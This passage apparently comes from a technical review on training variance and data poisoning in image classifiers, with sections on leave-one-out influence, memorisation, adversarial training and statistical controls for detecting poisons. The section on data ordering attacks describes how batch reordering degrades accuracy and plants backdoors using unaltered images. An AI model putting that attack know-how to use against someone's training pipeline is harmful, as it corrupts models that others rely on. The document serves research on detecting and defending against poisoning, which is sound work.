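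| Network and data | Disagreement, all sources varied | Disagreement, one bit changed | Noise left after pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 0.0% | about 0% |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 6.4% | 50% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 23.4% | 94% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.56% | 0.30% | 54% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% | 99% |
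| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% | nearly 100% |

These averages over test images are probably close to the best that pairing can achieve, because exchanging a training example usually changes the weights by more than one bit. For the ResNets, sharing a seed removes almost none of the noise, so measuring the effect of the poison's content requires averaging over many runs. A successful poison moves the target's margin towards the attacker's class more often than away from it, whereas divergence alone should scatter the margin in both directions.

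### Where training is calmer

Pairing works well for the linear classifier because its loss is convex. After a one-bit change to its starting weights, the classifier stayed extremely close to the original throughout training, and no test prediction changed. New starting weights still changed 0.5% of predictions, and varying every source of training variance changed 5.5%, probably because training hadn't settled exactly at the minimum. Jordan trained a linear model with regularisation, which discourages large weights, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points between runs.

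Retraining only the last layer of a network should vary similarly little from run to run, for the same reason. The predictions are more stable than the weights, which is why the 23-degree rotation in the dog-and-fish experiment was hard to interpret.

Fine-tuning every layer from pretrained weights can also be more stable. When Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, perturbations generally caused smaller barriers than in training from scratch. More pretraining made these image networks more stable, but it didn't always help language models. On two of five language tasks, a BERT model with two million steps of pretraining had larger barriers than versions with 20,000 or 200,000 steps.

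Results can vary widely between runs even when fine-tuning is short. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, with three passes through 3,668 examples of a sentence-comparison task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but little of that reflected real differences in quality between runs. The larger model's test error had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and the estimated standard deviation in quality was 2.08 points. An investigator who fine-tunes from trained weights therefore still needs to measure the variance of that setup.

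Some changes make trained networks differ less overall without making training less sensitive to small perturbations. When Summers and Dinneen made ResNet-14 eight times wider, disagreement between networks fell from 10.7% to 3.8%, but a one-bit change alone still caused 3.8% disagreement. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks reduced disagreement between such groups to 2.0%. Clipping the gradient of each batch did not change the variability. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider, shallower network with a slower initial rise in the learning rate was more stable, but perturbations at the start of training still produced barriers.

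### When someone chooses the order

Repeated runs with random seeds show how much ordinary batch orders matter, but not how much damage the worst order could do. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who controls the order of the data but changes none of the examples.

Two steps of gradient descent show why the order matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights, H₁ and H₂ their matrices of second derivatives, and η the learning rate. If batch 1 comes first, the weights change by approximately

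−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

If batch 2 comes first, the last term is η²H₁g₂ instead. The main term is the same in both cases, but the small order-dependent terms add up over many steps.

The attacker trained a smaller stand-in network alongside the victim's and sorted the batches by the stand-in's loss, for example from lowest to highest. This reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, depending on the sorting pattern, while its training accuracy stayed above 99%. On a news classification task, the same attack changed accuracy by less than one point. Sorting individual images into new batches reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about chance, although every image still appeared exactly once per pass.

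A drop of 11 or 12 points is far larger than the variation Summers and Dinneen found across random orders, which had a standard deviation of 0.25 points on a similar network. Ordinary training variance therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the damage from a deliberately chosen order.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only unaltered, correctly labeled images. They calculated the gradient that a batch of images with triggers and false labels would produce, then searched 300 random batches of ordinary images for the one with the closest gradient. When they had full access to the model and used batches of 32 images and a trigger resembling a flag, the attack success rate averaged 91%, compared with 11% after normal training and almost 100% after training on images that actually contained the trigger. Test accuracy was 78.5%, about one point lower than after normal training.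 With a trigger of nine white lines, the success rate was only 34%.

The backdoor attack needed more than reordering, since the attacker could also repeat some images and leave others out. But the dataset contained no poisoned example, so removing examples one at a time could not have found one. Finding the cause would require a record of which images went into each batch.

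## What one ordinary example changes in standard and robustly trained models

A poisoned example's effect is hard to interpret without measuring the effect of ordinary examples. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) retrained networks with one randomly chosen training example removed and counted the predictions that changed. They were studying fairness, since a bank's loan decision looks arbitrary if it depends on whether an unrelated person once applied there.

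They define the leave-one-out unfairness of an input x as the largest value, over every training example i and every class k, of

|Pr(k is predicted for x, trained on all the data) − Pr(k is predicted for x, trained without i)|

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, which Black and Fredrikson removed from their experiments as far as they could. They fixed all seeds, gave every network the same starting weights and switched off the random variation in GPU arithmetic. Each probability is then 0 or 1, so an input either changes class or doesn't.

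### Two ways to count the changes

For each dataset, one baseline network was trained, along with up to 100 others that each had a different example left out of training. Each network's predictions over the whole dataset were then compared with the baseline's.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Removals tried | Predictions changed by at least one removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 800 | 100 | about 7% |
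| Adult | Income above $50,000 or not | about 15,000 | 100 | about 10% |
| Seizure | Seizure or not, from brain recordings | about 8,000 | 100 | about 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Type of clothing | 60,000 | 100 | 6–8% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Same person in two photographs or not | about 6,900 | 50 | about 77% |

The last column counts every input whose predicted class changed in any of the 50 or 100 retrained networks, so it can only grow with the number of removals. A single removal changes a smaller share, on the order of 1% for German Credit and Seizure and a few per cent for Adult and Fashion-MNIST. Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other input.

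In one case from the Adult data, the example removed from training was a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry and had left school after the eleventh grade. The network trained with him predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000, but the network trained without him predicted the opposite. Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

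Training on the face dataset was still partly random because the program drew new pairs of photographs as it went, and Black and Fredrikson couldn't hold those pairs constant within the computer's memory. Models trained on two datasets that differed in one image gave different answers on 12% of pairs, though accuracy changed by less than 2%. When they repeated the experiment with a smaller, fixed set of training pairs and 25 removals, at least one removal still changed the answer on about 69% of pairs. So the random pairs probably don't explain most of the 77%, but the fixed set also produced a worse classifier, with 76% accuracy instead of 87%.

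Neither accuracy nor dataset size predicted how many inputs would change class. Fashion-MNIST has 75 times as many training examples as German Credit but had about the same share of unstable predictions. High confidence didn't prevent a change either, since on most of the datasets, many of the inputs that changed class had a baseline confidence above 90%.

Linear classifiers were much steadier on every dataset except the faces, where the linear model was right only 58% of the time and guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Nearly all the inputs whose predictions changed were close to the decision boundary. On every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, their baseline confidence was within 10 percentage points of an even split.

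### One removal compared with a new seed

Black and Fredrikson also trained on fixed data with 100 different seeds and counted changed predictions in the same way. New seeds changed more predictions than removals did on German Credit and Fashion-MNIST, and fewer on Adult and Seizure. Changing the architecture also changed a substantial share of predictions, but the researchers compared only three architectures per dataset, so each prediction had far fewer chances to change.

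All those comparisons used a single baseline network. If it happened to classify some inputs unusually, nearly every other network would disagree with it on those inputs. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, avoided this problem by comparing networks with each other. For each kind of change, they trained 500 networks per tabular dataset and 200 per image dataset, drew small random groups (24 networks for the tabular data), and counted the test inputs on which at least two networks in a group disagreed.

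| Dataset | Networks with different seeds | Networks each missing one example |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 26.2% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Colorectal tissue images | 3.7% | 4.2% |

Here changing the seed had a larger effect than removing one example on six of the seven datasets, including Adult and Seizure. On those six, removing one example changed the predictions for a third to three quarters as many inputs as changing the seed did. That is a large effect for one example out of thousands, which suggests that the example itself may contribute little to it.

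### The example or the disturbance

Removing an example takes away its gradient, but like adding one, it can also change how the program shuffles all the others, even with the same seed. Without shuffling, every example after the gap moves up one place, so each later batch loses one example to the batch before it and gains one from the batch after. Black and Fredrikson don't describe keeping the remaining examples in their original batches, so their counts may reflect the changed batches as well as the missing example.

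A program could keep the training order the same by leaving the example in its batch and multiplying its loss by zero. The weights would still differ slightly after that batch, and in deep networks a change to a single weight can grow until the trained models disagree as much as models from separate training runs. Fixing the seed therefore can't separate the effect of the example's content from the effect of making any small change to training.

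The definition of leave-one-out unfairness separates one example's effect from training variance if training stays random. Suppose 99% of training runs approve a certain loan applicant, and removing any one other person from the data doesn't change that rate. Each person's true influence is then zero. But suppose the seed is fixed, and each removal disturbs training as much as a new seed would. If the baseline approves the applicant, each of 100 removals has a 1% chance of reversing the decision, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The experiment would then probably give the applicant the highest possible unfairness score, even though no one person's removal changes the probability of approval.

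The changes overlapped heavily, which fits this explanation. If the removal that changed 2% of the Adult predictions was typical, and different removals affected unrelated inputs, 100 removals would have changed about 87% of predictions at least once. Only about 10% changed, so at 2% per removal, each affected input changed in about 20 of the 100 networks on average. Inputs that are unstable under any disturbance would change repeatedly like this, whereas an input that depends on one particular training example would change only once.

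The affected inputs also had no obvious connection with the missing example. In a two-dimensional illustration by Black and Fredrikson, the decision boundary barely changed near the missing point but moved in distant regions. Linear classifiers changed less, which makes sense because their loss is convex and the path of training matters little.

Investigators of poisoning have to establish what the suspected example itself did, so they need to distinguish its effect from ordinary training variance. The distinction may not matter to someone refused a loan, since the decision is arbitrary either way.

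### Ordinary examples with a consistent effect

Some ordinary examples do have effects that survive averaging over many runs. Feldman and Zhang looked for such examples without retraining separately for each one. They trained many networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each training example, they then compared accuracy on a test input between the networks that had seen the example and those that had not. They define memorisation as an example's influence on its own prediction. A value near 1 means that networks get the example right only if they have trained on it.

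Of 2,000 networks, about 1,400 include a given example and 600 don't, so the standard error of the difference is at most 0.024. Differences in seeds and in the other missing examples add noise to the comparison but don't bias it towards either group. The estimate differs slightly from leave-one-out retraining because it measures what an example adds to 70% of the data, rather than to all the other examples. An example with a close duplicate may therefore seem more influential than it is in the full dataset, where the duplicate is always present. The review *SoK* (2023) nevertheless describes such estimates as reasonably accurate, even for large datasets.

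Feldman and Zhang kept pairs of training and test examples from the same class if the training example's memorisation was at least 0.25 and its influence on the test example was at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Networks trained | High-influence pairs | Test examples affected | Affected by only one training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4,000 | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
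| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Chance alone would hardly ever produce an influence of 0.15, which is at least six standard errors from zero. Values just above the threshold are still likely to be overestimates, because the selection favours pairs whose errors raised the estimate. To check this, Feldman and Zhang ran the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time. They found 1,095 pairs in one run and 1,062 in the other, and about 82% of the pairs from each run also appeared in the other.

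Most of these pairs look alike, unlike the service worker and the self-employed woman. Influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken on the same occasion. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those mostly linked visually similar images from different sources. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 888 test images they were estimated to influence fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from those 888 images.

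These figures also allow a rough check on the fixed-seed experiments. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 1,015 high-influence pairs, so removing 100 training images at random would break up about two pairs, affecting about 0.02% of the 10,000 test images. Black and Fredrikson's 100 removals changed 6–8% of predictions on Fashion-MNIST, several hundred times that share. The datasets differ, and the pair count leaves out weaker influences and examples from other classes. But the gap is so large that most of the changes in the fixed-seed experiment probably came from disturbed training.

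An influential training example can matter far more for one input than random removals suggest. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for such examples. They ranked training examples by their likely effect on a chosen prediction, changed the labels of a few, and retrained the model to see whether the prediction changed. Across more than 1,100 test cases on seven datasets, they changed only a small subset of labels. However, changing a label is a stronger intervention than removing an example, and retraining can change a prediction for unrelated reasons.

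A high memorisation score doesn't show that an example is poisoned, because unusual and mislabelled benign examples can also score high. An attacker can also manipulate the score. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes an attack that produces high-scoring inputs using only a model's outputs.

Retraining only the last layer without a suspected poison can miss the poison's effect if the earlier layers have trained on it. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on each 70% subset. This took 720 times less computing, but the number of training images with memorisation above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen features had already been learned from every image, including those missing from the subset.

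### Robust training doesn't make retraining steadier

A classifier is robust, in one sense, if small changes to an input don't alter its prediction. Black and Fredrikson tested with three methods whether such a classifier also depends less on individual training examples.

Adversarial training looks for a harmful small change to each training input and trains on the altered input with the correct label. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, and others write it as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the changes:

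minimise, over the weights, the average of [the largest loss on (x + δ, y) for any δ of size at most ε]

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate maximum by repeatedly moving the input a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, and pulling it back if it goes further than ε from the original. Black and Fredrikson used ten steps. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty for lack of robustness to the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The penalty's weight sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

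Randomized smoothing, as they used it, does not change training. To classify an input, the program adds random noise to thousands of copies of it, runs the trained network on each copy, and returns the most common class.

Both forms of adversarial training, PGD and TRADES, roughly doubled the share of unstable predictions in most cases, and on German Credit the increase was nearly threefold. The paper's introduction gives the largest increase as fivefold. On Adult, about 25% of predictions changed in at least one of the 100 retrained PGD networks, compared with about 10% for standard training. On Seizure, TRADES raised the share but PGD did not. Smoothing usually changed the share by less than one percentage point. The experiments on faces did not include robust training.

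Smoothing averages over noise, which may hide the effect of removing an example when the removal moves the boundary only slightly and irregularly. If the boundary moves further than the noise reaches, the vote changes too. Smoothing also can't undo differences between two networks that have already trained to different solutions.

The increase under adversarial training may have more than one cause. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 78.8%, and less accurate networks generally disagree more often. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the result on Adult, where it fell by only two points. Black and Fredrikson also used smaller batches for adversarial training than for standard training on German Credit (4 versus 32) and Adult (32 versus 128). With smaller batches, each example has a larger share of the gradient and training takes more steps. On Seizure, where they list the same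 batch size for all models, PGD made no difference. The experiment therefore shows that these robust training recipes were less stable than these standard ones, but not how much of the difference came from the adversarial inputs.

Robust training may have larger training variance than standard training, so a clean robust model isn't necessarily a steadier baseline. Comparing a clean robust network with a poisoned standard one would also mix the effect of the poison with that of the training recipe. Each recipe needs its own clean runs, with the same batch size and learning rate as the runs that include the suspected example.

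### Why adversarial training might depend more on single examples

Theory gives one reason to expect less stability. The proof by Hardt and colleagues follows two training runs and relies on the gradient changing smoothly with the weights. In adversarial training, two networks with almost the same weights can find different worst-case changes to the same image, and their gradients can then differ abruptly. The stability analysis in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robust training methods, allows for this with an extra term. After a step on the same example, with learning rate α,

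new gap between the weights ≤ (1 + αβ) × old gap + η

where β limits the smooth part of the gradient's change and η allows for the jumps. In ordinary training with a smooth loss, η is zero. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) finds a similar effect for convex losses when several computers train together. There, part of the bound comes from the size of the adversarial changes, and part builds up over the training steps. These are upper limits, so they show only that the usual guarantee is weaker. The true gap could still be small.

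Memorisation gives another reason, because adversarial training can add more weight to hard examples than to easy ones. In logistic regression, an example's weight in the gradient is 1 − σ(s), where s is the score for its correct class and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the model's confidence in that class. Suppose an adversarial change can lower any score by 0.8. The weight of an easy example with a score of 5 rises from 0.007 to 0.015, still close to zero, while the weight of a hard example with a score of 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.45. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simple linear model and reports the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training made the hard examples much harder and left the easy ones nearly unchanged.

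One network trained with PGD on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% accuracy on adversarially altered versions of the 5,000 hardest. Another, trained the same way but without those 5,000, got 0% on them. For the 5,000 easiest images, a network that hadn't trained on them still did well. Robust training evidently fitted the hard images one by one and learned nothing from the rest of the data that carried over to them.

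Removing the 10,000 hardest training images raised accuracy on altered test images from 51.8% to 53.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones from 87.2% to 84.7%. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models tend to memorise more of their training examples, which makes it easier to tell whether a given example was in the training data.

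Lee and colleagues removed thousands of images at a time, so their results don't measure the influence of any single image. If a hard image's label has to be memorised, removing that image alone would probably change the network's prediction for it. It's less clear whether removing it would also change the prediction for a different image. Black and Fredrikson's count includes such changes, but it can't separate them from changes caused by disturbed training. Retraining robust networks on subsamples of the data, using Feldman and Zhang's method, could settle this, but it would take thousands of adversarial training runs.

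### Training against simulated poisons

Adversarial training can nevertheless block some crafted poisons. Geiping and colleagues adapted it so that the network practises on simulated poisoning attacks. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It randomly assigns about three quarters of the images to be stand-in poisons and treats the rest as targets.
2. It chooses a false label for the targets, namely the most common label among the stand-in poisons.
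3. It alters the stand-in poisons for five steps, so that training on them would push the network towards that false label.
4. It trains the network on the altered images and the targets, all with their original labels.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 targets per attack, MetaPoison's success rate in networks trained from scratch fell from 69.5% to 10%, and the rate for a stronger attack of the same kind fell from 90% to zero. With only 20 trials, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

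Another test compared the method with ordinary adversarial training. Only the last layer was retrained, and the attacker used an improved feature collision attack that poisoned 1% of the data, or 500 images.

| Training method | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, changes up to 8 brightness levels | 5% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, changes up to 16 brightness levels | 5% | 59.0% |
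| Simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly stopped this attack, even though Black and Fredrikson found that it made networks more sensitive to the removal of an ordinary example. These findings are compatible because adversarial training suppresses the large changes in features that a feature collision must produce from small changes in pixels, but it does not limit how far two training runs diverge. When Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of a network defended with simulated poisons, the poisons no longer gathered around the target. The network assigned the few that came close to the target's true class, as if they were mislabelled pictures of the target.

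Geiping and colleagues report no test with a single poison. Their stated budgets were 1% of the data for targeted attacks and 5% for backdoors, and they chose strong attacks because attacks that barely work fail under almost any change to training. A single poison barely works against a network trained from scratch, so a drop in its success rate might reflect only the change in training recipe.

Manoj and Blum tested ordinary adversarial training (PGD) against backdoors, again with many poisons. With 5% of the data poisoned, standard training fitted 99% of the training labels, including most of the false ones. PGD training fitted only 93%, which suggests that it left many of the poisons unlearned. Each poison carried a small trigger, so it still closely resembled correctly labelled images of its original class.

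A mislabelled exact copy of the target is a different case because it doesn't rely on a small change in pixels. If no similar training image has a conflicting label, an adversarially trained network may memorise the copy just as it memorises hard benign images.

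## Testing a poisoned example against benign controls

A target can change class after a poisoning because of the pixels the attacker altered, the poison's label, the photograph the attacker started from, or the disturbance that any added example causes. Comparing poisoned models with clean ones lumps these causes together. To separate them, an investigator can train five groups of models with the same recipe, each over many seeds. The groups differ only in what the investigator adds to the training data:

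- nothing
- a random benign example
- the base image that the attacker started from, unaltered and correctly labelled
- a mislabelled but otherwise unaltered image
- the crafted poison

The target's average margin in one group minus its average in another then answers a specific question:

| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Poison minus nothing | The total effect of adding the poison |
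| Random benign minus nothing | The effect of adding an ordinary example |
| Poison minus random benign | How much more the poison does than an ordinary example |
| Base image minus random benign | Whether the attacker's starting image already mattered |
| Poison minus base image | The effect of the attacker's alterations |
| Poison minus mislabelled image | How the poison compares with a labelling error |

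The right mislabelled image to use as a control depends on the attack. For a backdoor poison with a false label, use of the base image with the same false label but no trigger isolates the trigger's effect when the two are compared. A clean-label poison has a correct label, so a better benchmark is an ordinary image from the target's class labelled as the attacker's class. An annotator could make that mistake, and it pushes the model's prediction for the target toward the attacker's class.

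"Poison minus nothing" shows what would have happened without the attacker, but it includes side effects unrelated to the poison's content. With 50,000 examples and batches of 500, each pass has exactly 100 batches. Adding one example creates a 101st batch with a single image, unless the program discards incomplete batches. That image, which is rarely the poison, counts 500 times as much as usual in the average gradient. The extra batch can also change the learning-rate schedule. A benign insertion has the same side effects, so they cancel in "poison minus random benign". If the benign example has the same label as the poison, the change in class balance cancels too.

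The test needs several benign examples because ordinary examples differ in their effects. Suppose an investigator trains a separate group of models for each of 19 random benign examples, with as many runs per group as for the poison. If the poison were another ordinary example, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of lowering the target's margin the most. But random draws will almost never include one of the rare benign images that strongly affect a given target. Those images usually resemble the target, so the images most similar to it make a tougher comparison.

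### Keeping the batches aligned

Paired runs need the same batches in every group. The simplest way to ensure this is to reserve one slot in the dataset and change only its contents.

For the group with no added example, the program can leave an image in the slot and multiply its loss by zero, as Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) did to remove training examples in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. The program must still divide the total loss by the full batch size, or the other images in the batch would gain a little weight. Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales features by their mean and spread within the batch, so an image with zero loss still affects how the network processes the others. Replacing the image with another one avoids this problem, but then the group tests the effect of a benign insertion instead of no insertion.

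### How many runs

Let d be the shift in the target's margin that the investigator wants to detect, divided by the margin's standard deviation over seeds. Suppose the test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, and detect a real shift of size d 80% of the time. For two independent groups, the number of runs in each is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation therefore takes 63 runs per group, or 126 in total.

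If paired runs have margins with correlation ρ, subtracting one from the other removes the noise they share. The number of pairs is then about

2(1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed for a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 63 |

With a correlation of 0.8, 26 paired runs are as informative as 126 unpaired ones. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples, so two more pairs would be safer. But pairing helps only if the two runs in each pair stay close together. In the experiments by Summers and Dinneen, changing a single bit still produced about half the usual noise in a small convolutional network and 99% of it in ResNet-14. Those estimates are based on changed predictions rather than margins, but they suggest that pairing would halve the number of runs needed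 for the small network and reduce it almost not at all for the ResNet. A few pilot pairs would show which case applies before the investigator chooses a design.

Small shifts take many runs to detect because the number needed is proportional to 1/d², where d is the shift in standard deviations. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 runs per group. In the MetaPoison experiment, 250 poisons moved a bird image's margin by an average of roughly 0.05 each. If the standard deviation over seeds was 2, detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about 25,000 runs per group.

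Counting flips instead of measuring margins makes the test weaker. Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution and averages one standard deviation above zero. A shift of half a standard deviation toward zero then raises the chance of a flip from 16% to 31%. Detecting that shift takes about 120 runs per group by counting flips, compared with 63 by measuring margins. If the margin instead averages three standard deviations above zero, the same shift raises the chance of a flip only from 0.13% to 0.62%, and detecting it by counting flips takes about 2,500 runs per group.

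An investigator who doesn't know the target may want to test every available input. With 10,000 test images and a 5% level, about 500 would seem to change even if the poison did nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.56 standard errors, and raises the runs needed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation from 63 to 234 per group. It often takes fewer runs to find the most affected input in one set and test only that input in a fresh set. A target that drew attention because it flipped also needs fresh runs. The model in which it flipped can't count as evidence, because the investigator chose the target based on that result.

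### A second set of groups for robust models

Robust training is a different procedure, so an investigator who wants robust benign models has to train all five groups again with it. "Poison minus base image" then gives one effect for standard training and another for robust training. The difference between these effects shows whether robust training weakens the poison.

That difference involves four groups instead of two, which doubles its variance, so detecting a change of half a standard deviation in the poison's effect takes about 126 runs per group. Adversarially trained models can also be less stable than standard ones. If the standard deviation of the target's margin were 1.5 times as large under the robust recipe, detecting the same absolute shift within the robust groups alone would take about 141 runs per group instead of 63. The two recipes may produce scores on different scales,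 so it helps to report the flip rate and the shift measured in standard deviations alongside the raw margins.

### A large test with ordinary examples

Nguyen, Seo and Oh come closest to running such tests on a large scale, though all their training examples were benign. They trained small convolutional networks on tiny subsets of a digit dataset and CIFAR-10, removed training images one at a time, and tested whether the loss on each test image changed. This gave 135,000 pairs of training and test images for the digits and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. They trained ten runs with each training image and ten without it, and saved the network after each of the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 networks on each side. In one experiment the starting weights varied between runs, and in another only the batch order did.

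| Training data | Test accuracy | Average p-value across starting weights | Average p-value across batch orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images of three digits | about 97% | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | about 37% | 0.692 | 0.487 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the removal had no effect. The paper also gives 0.623 for what seems to be the same experiment as the 0.487. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training noise often hides the influence of a single example, and that starting weights contribute more of this noise than batch order does. They interpret the 0.025 to mean that almost every digit image consistently influences every test image across batch orders.

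The general conclusion is plausible, but the paper's test doesn't support such precise readings. It compares each of the 50 networks trained with the image to each of the 50 trained without it, and its formula treats the 2,500 differences as independent measurements. Because there were only 50 networks on each side, this makes the standard error about seven times too small. The five checkpoints from each run are also very similar. If they are practically copies, each side has only ten independent measurements, and the standard error is about 16 times too small. Adding more checkpoints lowered the p-values, but this formula would lower them even if the checkpoints contained no new information.

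Ignoring the pairing, by contrast, makes the difference look noisier than it is. Two runs with the same starting weights may have similar losses even when one image is missing from one of them, so the average difference between them can be very steady. Comparing every network with every other one brings back all the variation between starting weights.

The high average p-values suggest that this second error was sometimes the larger one. If no removal had any effect, a calibrated test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and real effects would only lower that average. But the average was 0.692 for CIFAR-10 across starting weights, 0.761 for a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, and 0.786 for a vision transformer on the three digits. Because the tests within an experiment share networks, one average could differ from 0.5 by chance, but high averages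 occurred repeatedly.

An average of 0.692 therefore doesn't show that the removals had no effect, nor does 0.025 show that nearly all of them did. Every run in the batch-order experiment also began from the same weights, so even a real effect might not appear with different starting weights. A sounder analysis would average the five checkpoints within each run, subtract the paired runs, and test the ten differences. With ten pairs, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference as large as the standard deviation of the differences.

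Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with low p-values in every experiment with convolutional networks, and they recommend relying on attributions only for such pairs. But a calibrated test of 250,000 pairs would produce about 12,500 p-values below 0.05 by chance, so confirming those pairs would require new runs.

Each removed image was 0.2% or 0.7% of the training data, a far larger share than one image among 50,000. If noise hides the effects of ordinary images in datasets this small, it probably hides most of them in larger datasets. A crafted poison might still have a detectable effect, because the attacker designed it to have an unusually large one.

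### Measuring the distance between distributions

A difference in means also misses a poison that only makes the target's margin more variable. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, compare the whole distributions instead. Let D be a dataset with a particular example and D′ the same dataset without it. For an input Q,

leave-one-out distinguishability = distance between (outputs on Q after training on D) and (outputs on Q after training on D′)

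where both distributions are over the randomness of training. Ye and colleagues mainly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly an output drawn from one distribution favours that distribution over the other, on average. For two normal distributions with equal spread, it is d²/2, so a shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125.

Estimates of this divergence are biased upwards. If an investigator fits normal curves to two groups of 50 runs drawn from the same distribution, the estimated divergence will still average about 0.04. The estimate for a poisoned example therefore needs to be compared with estimates for benign controls, just as a difference in means does.

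To avoid retraining, Ye and colleagues model the network as a Gaussian process, in which the outputs on any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. Very wide networks with random weights behave like this before training. The model then has exact formulas for the outputs after fitting the data. Suppose it has fitted everything except an example S with label y. Let m(S) and v(S) be the mean and variance of its output on S, c the covariance between its outputs on S and Q, and s² the assumed noise in the labels. Adding S changes the output on Q as follows:

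change in mean = [c / (v(S) + s²)] × (y − m(S))

fall in variance = c² / (v(S) + s²)

The first formula has the same form as Hayase and Oh's formula for one backdoor poison. The second formula doesn't include the label y, so in this model a mislabelled image and a correctly labelled copy of it reduce the spread by the same amount and can be distinguished only by the mean. Real networks may behave differently because their features change during training.

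Ye and colleagues checked the model on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. For each of 90 randomly chosen training images, they trained 50 fully connected networks with the image and 50 without it, then compared the two groups. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences. Computing the predictions took 40 minutes of GPU time, while the retraining took 100 hours. This supports using the model to choose which examples to test by retraining, at least for fully connected networks, although none of the 90 images was a crafted poison.

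The two distributions usually differed most when the test input was the added example itself or a slightly changed version of it. An example's presence is therefore much easier to detect than its effect on a different image.

### Telling from one model whether an example was present

Membership tests use that signal to decide whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a widely used version, which works as follows:

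1. Train many comparison models on random halves of a dataset, so that each example is in half of the training sets.
2. For each model, record log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the example's label.
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the example and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. Compute the same value for the model under investigation, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

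A high ratio is evidence that the model was trained on the example. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same value catches more cases at the same false-alarm rate, provided the two curves are right.

The value in the second step is the score of the labelled class minus a smooth version of the highest score among the other classes. It is nearly the same as the margin, which Carlini and colleagues found works about as well. They chose this scale because its values roughly follow a normal curve, while raw losses and confidences don't. That also makes the margin a good choice for the group comparisons above.

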